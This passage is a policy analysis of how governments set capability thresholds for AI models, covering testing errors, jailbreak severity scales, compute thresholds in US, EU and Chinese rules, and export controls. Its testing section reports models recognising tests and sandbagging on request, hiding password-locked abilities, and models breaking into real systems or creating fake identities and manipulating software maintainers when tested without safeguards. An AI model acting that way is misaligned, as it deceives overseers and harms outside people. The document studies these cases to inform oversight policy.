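To set the threshold, officials have to decide how much extra harm is too much. A rough estimate of the harm a model adds in a year is N × (p₁ − p₀) × D, where N is the number of people who attempt an attack, p₁ and p₀ are their chances of success with and without the model, and D is the damage from one success. If 1,000 criminals attack companies each year, a model raises their success rate from 2% to 5%, and each success costs $1 million, the model adds $30 million of damage. Now suppose five people try to start a pandemic, the model raises their chances from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a pandemic costs $10 trillion. The added harm is $50 billion, even though the model raised their chances by a smaller factor.

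These numbers are invented, and real ones for biology would be little better than guesses. Estimates for hacking could at least draw on insurers' and police records of cyberattacks. Officials should also subtract the damage that defenders prevent with the same model, which could be large for hacking and is probably smaller for weapons biology. Developers revise their own thresholds as they learn more. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

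### How tests go wrong

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model can take over a certain network in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers also have smaller budgets than some attackers, and they test a model before anyone has written the best software for using it. A cautious regulator would therefore set the threshold somewhat below the level it considers dangerous.

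A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. AI models can often recognise tests without anyone programming them to. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues gave models records of tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges.

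A model that recognises a test won't necessarily sandbag, or do worse on purpose. But van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could sandbag when told to, scoring lower on questions about dangerous knowledge while doing as well as before on harmless ones. A developer could use the same method to stay below a legal threshold. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but it acknowledges that this judgement is limited by the possibility that they recognise tests more often than it believes.

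Fine-tuning can reveal some of the abilities a model hides in testing. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then found that further training on a few good examples often restored it. Government testers therefore need permission to fine-tune a model as well as to send it questions.

Leaked questions cause the opposite error, because a model that has seen the answers in training looks more capable than it is. Testers can avoid this by keeping questions secret and replacing them regularly. Once the strongest models all get nearly full marks, a test is saturated and can no longer show which of them is more dangerous, so testers have to replace it.

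Even an accurate score may not predict harm, partly because simulated networks usually have no defenders. Still, the skills in these tests carry over to at least some real targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. These cases don't provide a general success rate, because the targets weren't a representative sample of organisations.

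All these errors matter more when dangerous models are rare. Suppose a government tests 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, using a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test flags 9 dangerous models, misses one, and wrongly flags about 9.5 of the 190 harmless ones, so a flagged model is slightly more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

| Procedure | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
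|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 200 once | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| Test all 200, then retest the flagged ones | 8.1 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Remove 150 harmless models with a cheap filter, then test the other 50 | 9 | 2 | 82% |

Retesting removes nearly all the false alarms but, on average, misses almost one more dangerous model. The figures also assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A model trained on leaked questions from both tests would probably get misleading scores on both. Filtering models first, for example by training compute, avoids many false alarms without a second test, provided the filter doesn't exclude a dangerous model. Given these error rates, a single flag is a good reason to test a model further, but not to take it off the market.

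### Should officials switch the safeguards off?

As the example of Heron and Egret showed, the choice to test a model with or without its safeguards can decide which products a threshold covers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same result if tested without safeguards, but with them, Mythos 5 might be above the threshold and Fable 5 below it.

Testing a model with its safeguards on measures more closely what the public can do with it. It also rewards a developer for building good filters. But a new jailbreak could suddenly push a product over the threshold after millions of people had started using it. The test also wouldn't measure what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what the developer's own staff could do with an unfiltered copy.

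A government should run both tests. It should use the test without safeguards to decide whether a rule covers the underlying model, then the test with safeguards to decide who may use each product and on what terms. This would let it cover both Anthropic models but open only Fable 5 to the public. For an open-weight model, it should rely almost entirely on the test without safeguards, since users can remove the safeguards cheaply.

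Testers need strong containment if they switch off a model's safeguards. In July the UK's AI Security Institute switched them off for Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and deliberately gave both models internet access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute traced these actions to a few connected behaviours and is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

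### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about how much one jailbreak of Fable 5 mattered, and they had no common way to measure it. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the system it was modeled on, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

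Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak separately on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain, 4, if it produces expert-level output or significantly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and a public jailbreak gets the top score for discoverability.

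The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak today scores zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

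The capability gain from a jailbroken model also depends on the quality of its output. If the model reports many flaws and most of them are false, the gain is lower because the attacker still needs an expert to sort through them.

The jailbreak that Amazon reported would score very low for capability gain on Anthropic's own test results, which showed that weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that supports its side of the June dispute. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, independently proposed a similar measure, "unlocks", which rates a jailbreak as less severe if it gives access to capabilities that are already available. The paper's other measures are how many subjects a jailbreak works on, whether it works for a single answer or for long autonomous tasks, and how many people could obtain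 or reproduce it.

CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process that reproduces each reported jailbreak and tries it on other companies' models. That would address the main weakness of Anthropic's draft: somebody has to find out what other models can do, and a developer defending its own product is a poor choice for the job. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own jailbreak ratings. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that they also cover capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

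### Executive Order 14409

The US government's main attempt to set a capability threshold is Executive Order 14409, the June 2 order on voluntary testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop the classified cyber test in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. The director of the NSA must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify whether testers should switch off a model's safeguards.

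A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer may work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model after the government's access period of up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may still wait much longer than 30 days, because a broad release usually comes after the trusted partners get access. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, so the label identifies models that are useful for defense as well as dangerous ones.

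The order's threshold covers only hacking, so a model that was exceptionally useful for making a weapon but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes. In May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

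Just Security argues that even without the order's disclaimer of licensing power, the president could not have lawfully created a mandatory licensing system unless an existing or new statute allowed it. The disclaimer limits only the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have. The action against Anthropic ten days later therefore did not legally contradict the disclaimer, although Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it a stark contradiction. The think tank's broader argument that the scheme is voluntary in name only is persuasive, given Kessler's warning at the July hearing to developers who stay away.

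### The August framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by early August and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has "state-of-the-art" abilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.

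During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Reviewing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate picture of the product, but it leaves little time to fix a problem before the planned launch. It also means the developer's staff may have been using the model for months before the government sees it.

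The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. This is a strange exception for a rule based on capability, since a downloaded model can break into a network just as well as a hosted one. Nolan notes that this leaves out the models that most worry Washington, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. However, a Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer its unreleased model to the NSA, so including open models would mainly have affected American developers. Some developers would prefer to be included because they fear that customers will choose closed models that appear to have government approval.

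Officials reviewed GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. The Center for American Progress cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. There has been little public information since August about how officials use the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models developers have submitted, or whether the NSA has put any of them above its threshold.

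Some secrecy makes sense because developers could train on public test questions, and attackers might learn from the harder ones. But examiners can keep the questions secret and still publish the topics and the passing score. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that Nolan quotes, objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

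The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Outside assessment would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, but it would make errors like the false alarms in the 200-model example easier to find.

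### Are capability rules too vague to enforce?

The framework's undefined terms support a common objection to capability rules. A developer can count the operations it used in training, but it can't know in advance whether an official will think its model "dangerous". A law that vague lets officials favour some companies over others, and a company they rule against can argue in court that it couldn't have known what the rule required. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found similar problems in developers' own safety frameworks, which sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

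A law can specify a test instead of trying to define danger. Britain had long banned driving while unfit through drink, and in 1967 it set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Some drivers just under the limit drive worse than others just over it, but the limit and how the police measure it are well known.

A rule for the invented model Heron could work the same way. It might cover any model that takes full control of at least three of ten secret test networks with its safeguards off, a budget of $1,000 per attempt, and up to 20 attempts at each network. The rule would name the assessor, allow fine-tuning, and give the developer a chance to challenge errors. If a result were close to the limit, the assessor would repeat the test on new networks. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as 80 milligrams is, but a developer could get a good idea of the result before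 launch by running a similar test in-house.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds several protections that such a rule would need. Under its proposal, auditors would be independent of the developer, have access to non-public information and choose their own measures. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when one of them is no longer true, for instance because the developer has changed the model. Letting findings lapse would help when new tools make an old model more capable, provided somebody notices the change.

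Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, so for now a regulator would have to rely partly on legal penalties for developers who rig a test.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the executive order has already begun the necessary work, because a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark. This is plausible for hacking, where taking over a test network is at least close to the crime. A legislature could base an equally exact rule on a virology exam, but a developer whose model scored too high could fairly object that nobody has shown that the exam predicts who can make a virus.

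## Can training compute, size or rank stand in for capability?

Most laws on advanced AI use a proxy threshold instead of a test of dangerous ability. The usual proxy is training compute, which the EU, California and New York have all adopted. Chinese officials have proposed two others, a model's size and its rank among the world's best models.

### Why lawmakers count compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but it can't predict in the same way how well the model will break into a network. To estimate compute, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose a company rents 30,000 chips that each perform up to 10^15 operations a second, gets 40% of that speed out of them and trains for 100 days. The run takes about 10^26 operations, so the company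 knows months ahead that it will reach California's threshold.

Outsiders can often check how much compute a model's training used. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to roughly 3 × 10^24 operations (FLOP) if each chip averaged about 400 trillion per second. Compute can also be estimated without chip data, because training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token (word fragment) of training text. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Many closed developers publish neither set of numbers, but a regulator can demand their records or ask the company that rented them the chips.

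More compute usually makes a model more capable. *Legal Considerations* reports that many people consider compute the best technical proxy because it tracks performance more closely than parameter count or dataset size, and is harder to manipulate. The paper also warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A model can therefore be more capable than expected from its compute, or more dangerous than expected from its general capability.

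### The thresholds in current law

The EU sets the lowest training-compute threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as its size, benchmark results and number of users. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

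California's SB 53 allows no such argument. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP regardless of what they can do, so a weak model that took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is covered and a more capable one that took 9 × 10^25 is not. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same threshold of 10^26. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute used to distill them cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the act much closer to California's law.

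| Measure | Compute line | Status | Other ways in or out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | The provider can rebut; the Commission can designate smaller models |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force | None; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect January 2027 | Close to California's |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 | Commerce could rewrite the technical conditions |

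President Biden's 2023 order, the last in the table, contained two definitions: a description of dangerous abilities and a compute threshold. The threshold determined which developers had to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. It was meant to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a replacement, but Commerce had not finished one when President Trump revoked the order.

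The EU and California apply their duties to open-weight models as well as closed ones. Export rules mostly do the opposite.

### Who answers for a modified model

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's open Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. No regulator could test them all, so a law needs a way to exclude most of them from testing.

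The Commission judges modifications to a model by the compute they use, with a threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. Almost nobody who fine-tunes a large model will reach it. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as DeepSeek used to train V3.

California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. According to *Legal Considerations*, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning because it adds the compute used in fine-tuning to the compute used in the original training run.

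These rules suit a company that adapts a model for tax advice. They work badly for dangerous modifications, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. Vonk estimated the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Under the EU rule, a person who does this does not count as the provider of a new model. Under California's method of counting compute, a modified copy of a sufficiently large model still meets the definition, but a duty to publish a transparency report is unlikely to deter someone who posts an unsafe copy anonymously.

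### How a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months, it falls to a tenth in h × log₂(10) months, or about 3.32h. With a halving time of eight months, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after about 27 months.

The eight-month figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% confidence interval ran from five to 14 months. The difference between the two ends of that range has a large effect over a few years.

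| Halving time | Time until a 10^26 ability costs 10^25 | Compute needed in December 2026 for an ability that took 10^25 in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 8 months | 27 months | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 14 months | 47 months | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023. On the middle estimate, a developer could now match the capability of a model trained at that threshold then with less than a twentieth of the compute. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so on the same estimate, matching a model trained at its threshold then would take a tenth of the compute by around the end of 2027.

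Later studies disagree about how fast this happens and for whom. In 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues combined scores from many benchmarks and found faster progress than the 2024 study, though their result was broadly consistent with it. Gundlach and colleagues argued the same year that much of the measured gain came from techniques that help most in very large training runs, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If they are right, a small laboratory can't assume that the compute it needs for a given capability falls tenfold every 27 months. None of these studies measured hacking or biological weapons capability, where the rate could be quite different.

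To address this problem, the May 2024 version of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, according to *Legal Considerations*. This tied the law to a fixed level of ability, so it could cover models trained with less compute. But developers would have had to compare their unfinished models with the best models of a past year, using benchmarks that might no longer distinguish between them.

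After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that test with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Under the cost test, a model could fall outside the bill because computing became cheaper, even if the model was just as capable. At 40% efficiency, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which costs $139 million at $2 an hour but $97 million at $1.40.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more models as companies build larger data centres. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. One of them is the original GPT-4 from 2023, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is much better at most technical work and, on the rough calculation above, took about a seventh as much compute. So the EU presumption covers GPT-4 but not the stronger gpt-oss-120b, unless the Commission designates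 it.

### How to stay below the line

A developer doesn't need to wait for general progress to build a highly capable model with less training compute than a legal threshold. Ansari cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for doing this, listed in the first four rows below.

| Technique | How it works | What a compute count does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Start from a smaller model that somebody has already trained | California adds the original run; the EU ignores most modifiers |
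| Reusing components | Build a new model partly out of trained pieces of old ones | Officials must decide whose compute belongs to each piece |
| Model expansion | Train a small model, then enlarge it and continue | Works only if the law fails to add the runs together |
| More computing at the time of use | Let the finished model reason longer or make many attempts | No current threshold counts it |
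| Distillation | Train on a stronger model's answers | The compute spent training the stronger model usually stays out of the count |
| Specialised data | Train a smaller model on one dangerous subject | The total is low however useful the model is in that subject |

Extra computing at the time of use is the hardest of these to fit into a training threshold, because it doesn't change the trained model. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 training FLOP when the model answers once might need only 10^24 if it samples many answers or reasons at greater length. The user or the hosting company decides how much of this computing to use, often long after the developer has filed its paperwork. The reduction in training compute depends on the task. Repeated attempts help most where the user can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, for example by testing whether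 a program breaks into a computer.

The 2023 order set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences, which could become dangerous well before they reached its general threshold of 10^26 FLOP. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one, though that doesn't make it a weapon. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act has a lower threshold of this kind. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold.

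Chinese open models are the strongest practical examples. DeepSeek's R1, which was built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding in January 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The study of hacking skills described earlier put GLM-5 less than six months behind the best closed models. By this estimate, both models' training compute is below the EU's threshold and far below California's.

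Compute still works as a first filter. Ansari calls thresholds necessary but insufficient, useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look. The threshold should be low, because testers never see a dangerous model that it misses, while a harmless one that it catches only takes up some of their time. So 10^25 is a better threshold for hacking than 10^26, and both are probably too high.

### The American control on model weights

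The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used a compute threshold to control exports of model weights. It created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

BIS left published weights out of the classification. It also left out closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foreign buyer who couldn't get the closed weights could have downloaded the better open ones, so requiring a licence would have burdened the exporter without keeping the capability from the buyer. In January 2025 this second exemption had no effect, because nobody was known to have published a model above 10^26. Meta's Llama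 3.1, the largest well-documented open model of the time, had taken about 4 × 10^25. But once somebody published a model above 10^26, the effective threshold would have risen to the level of that model, and it would have kept rising with each better open model.

Fine-tuned models complicate both exemptions. On an ordinary reading of the rule, a controlled model would stay controlled after a little further training, since the original 10^26 operations were still part of its training. A private copy of a published model is harder to classify. If a company downloads open weights and fine-tunes them without releasing the result, the new model is unpublished, but nearly all of the compute behind it went into weights that anyone can download. Controlling the copy because of that compute would achieve little. It would make sense to control it if fine-tuning had added a dangerous skill, but regulators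 can't tell that from a count of operations.

*Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, an analysis on a personal website, points out that the Diffusion Rule expressly preserved access to models through APIs, which let outside software use a hosted model. A customer in Lisbon could have kept sending questions to a model whose weights Anthropic could not ship there without a licence. The June 2026 letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much stricter because it also cut off this kind of access.

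4E091 never took practical effect, because the Trump administration decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule shortly before companies had to comply. The November 2026 chip rule then removed the classification. No American export rule now controls a model based on its training compute, although unpublished weights remain subject to the general regulations and to any letter BIS sends.

While the exemption for published weights lasted, a company could end the licence requirement by posting its weights on the internet, the one form of release that nobody can reverse. BIS could have asked for a review before first publication, but that would have raised the free-speech questions the government faced in the encryption cases.

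### China's three tests

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), a draft addition to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It covers 40 technologies, 23 in AI and 17 in biomedicine and solar power.

Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese magazine, sets out the tests for large models. The core technology of a model needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

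- it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks in the global top ten.

Combining the proxies corrects some of the faults of each. Because meeting any one of them is enough to trigger the rule, a developer can't avoid it by training a huge model cheaply or a small one extremely well. The same article reports separate limits based on data, including a complete ban on exporting models that are trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and then used to provide services.

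The draft then exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, as Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) also reported. This exemption covers most of the famous Chinese models.

| Model | Test it meets | Weights | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Size | Published | Exempt |
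| Qwen3.8-Max | Size | Published in an open version | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Rank; at 1.6 trillion parameters it is too small for the size test | Published | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Size | Closed | Needs a licence |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (*Science and Technology Daily*, 科技日报, 2026). It was also the open model that once took over a whole simulated company network in testing. Anyone can download Kimi K3, while Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 needs a licence. In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (*People's Daily*, 人民日报, 2026) described K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world.

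Officials may have considered something stricter than the October draft. In July, Stratfor's *China* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that their talks with AI companies covered possible restrictions on advanced models, potentially including open-weight ones. Under the draft, however, companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, with approval almost as soon as they apply, the commerce ministry told reporters (商务部, 2026). Publishing a new model above the thresholds therefore seems to require a filing but no real review. The filing would still notify officials before a release, and a later government could turn that requirement into a power to block releases.

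The ministry also answered the question that American lawyers were still arguing about. Under the draft, a technology export occurs when the technology itself moves from China to another country. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website is therefore not an export, but installing the model on servers abroad is. A company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence.

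Rong connects this focus on transfer to the case of Manus, which came before the draft. Manus, a Chinese AI agent company, moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Size, compute and rank are sensible measures for a government that wants to stop valuable technology from leaving, but they are less useful for judging danger, because an expensive, leading model is worth keeping whether or not it can hack.

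Other items in the draft do concern danger. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require licences for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. It also sets numerical limits for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Rong, one limit covers agents that can break a job into at least 20 steps with at least 80% precision and complete at least 90% of the resulting subtasks. Another covers agents that can use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one at least 90% of the time.

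These tests measure abilities, unlike the tests for large models, but they don't measure harm. An agent that books flights and files expenses through 200 services could exceed the limit on tools, while one that hacks into hospital systems with five tools would not.

Comments on the draft closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version. Until they do, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use, or come under foreign control. Registration already applies to deals in progress. The ministry has also promised to remove technology from the list once it is no longer advanced, so the fixed numbers may rise.

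### What size and rank measure

A model's parameters are easy to count, but the number is a weaker guide to capability than it used to be. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model into parts and uses only a few of them for each word. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Adding parts raises the total without making each answer much more expensive, and a developer near a limit of 2 trillion parameters could leave out a few parts to stay under it. Nvidia similarly designed its H20 chip to fall just below a US export limit.

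Rank has no fixed connection to danger. A top-ten rule covers ten models whether none are dangerous or forty are. Which models one country's rule covers also depends on launches in other countries. Suppose a closed Chinese model with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained below the compute line, ranks ninth. If OpenAI and Google each release a better model, it falls to eleventh and its developer no longer needs a licence, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

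A rule based on rank also has to specify the ranking. The draft refers to capability, but capability rankings differ depending on whether they test mathematics, coding or users' preferences. A top ten by usage would be different again, and would mostly identify models that are good value. In August DeepSeek V4 Flash topped the weekly usage table of OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. It was three places above V4 Pro, according to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *国产大模型改写全球AI调用版图* (2026). V4 Flash was low-priced, officially at one yuan per million tokens of input and two per million of output.

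Developers can also influence rankings. A developer that wants the prestige of a high rank can train its model on public test questions, and one that wants to avoid a licence can withhold its model or submit a weaker version. A company could also push its own older model out of the top ten by releasing several variants of a new one. Counting only each developer's best model would prevent this.

A cutoff based on rank has one advantage over a compute threshold such as 10^26 operations, because officials never have to update it. If regulators have the staff to examine only ten models, the ten most capable are a reasonable place to start, but regulators should not assume that a model is safe once it leaves the list.

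### The proposed Chinese reference line

American officials have reportedly discussed a relative threshold of their own. On July 13 the Washington Post reported that the government and the AI industry were exploring a framework for releasing open models, possibly using the abilities of leading Chinese open models as a reference point. According to a secondary account of the report, an American model that did not exceed that reference point could go through a shorter release process. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* stresses that the Post relied on one anonymous source and that the White House has not confirmed the report or published a draft. People retelling the story online soon turned it into a rule that American models must not surpass Chinese ones, which the Post did not report.

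The framework the White House completed in August excludes open-weight models. A reference line could therefore shorten their review only if officials created a new review process for them, and there is no public sign that they have.

The idea is still worth examining because it puts marginal risk into a rule. If a foreign competitor has published a model, Washington can't withdraw it, and blocking an equally capable American model leaves users with the foreign one. This is a real commercial concern, since BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reported in August that Chinese developers had made four of the five best open-weight models. A relative line also moves by itself, so officials would not have to keep raising a threshold, as they did with computer speeds between 1996 and 2002. 4E091 applied the same reasoning to closed weights, and foreign availability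 has long served a similar purpose in export law.

The line would be difficult to find because assessments of how models compare can differ. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language news, carried a report that DeepSeek V4 performed comparably to GPT-5.5 on many tasks. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. A developer that wanted a quick release would cite the report, while a cautious official would cite CAISI's assessment.

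A single overall score could also hide a dangerous ability. Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 70 on hacking and 40 on weapons biology, which sets the line at an average of 55. An American model that scores 50 and 58 averages 54 and falls below the line, although it is far ahead in biology. The rule would need a separate line for each danger, but there are hardly any published comparisons for setting one in biology.

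Even an accurate reference line can allow the release of a model that is still dangerous. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to fewer than 200 organisations because of what it could do to other people's software. By August, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone could download, had come close to it on ExploitBench. With the reference line at GLM-5.3's level, an American company could have published the weights of a model almost as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, after a light review. Defenders had gained four months to repair their software, and some would have used them well, but the release of GLM-5.3 would not make an unrepaired hospital network any safer.

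A second model can add harm even if it has no new abilities, and a comparison of capability scores would miss that harm. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, so running it requires an expensive server. Suppose only 300 of 1,000 criminals can run it, and a model this capable raises each user's chance of a successful attack by three percentage points. If an American company then publishes an equally capable model that runs on a laptop, the other 700 can use that one. If each successful attack causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage rises by $21 million.

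The line would also only rise, since nobody can unpublish a model. The least cautious Chinese laboratory would in effect decide what Americans may publish. If each country let its companies match the other's latest open release, and one of them occasionally went slightly beyond it, both countries could reach a level that neither would have permitted at the start.

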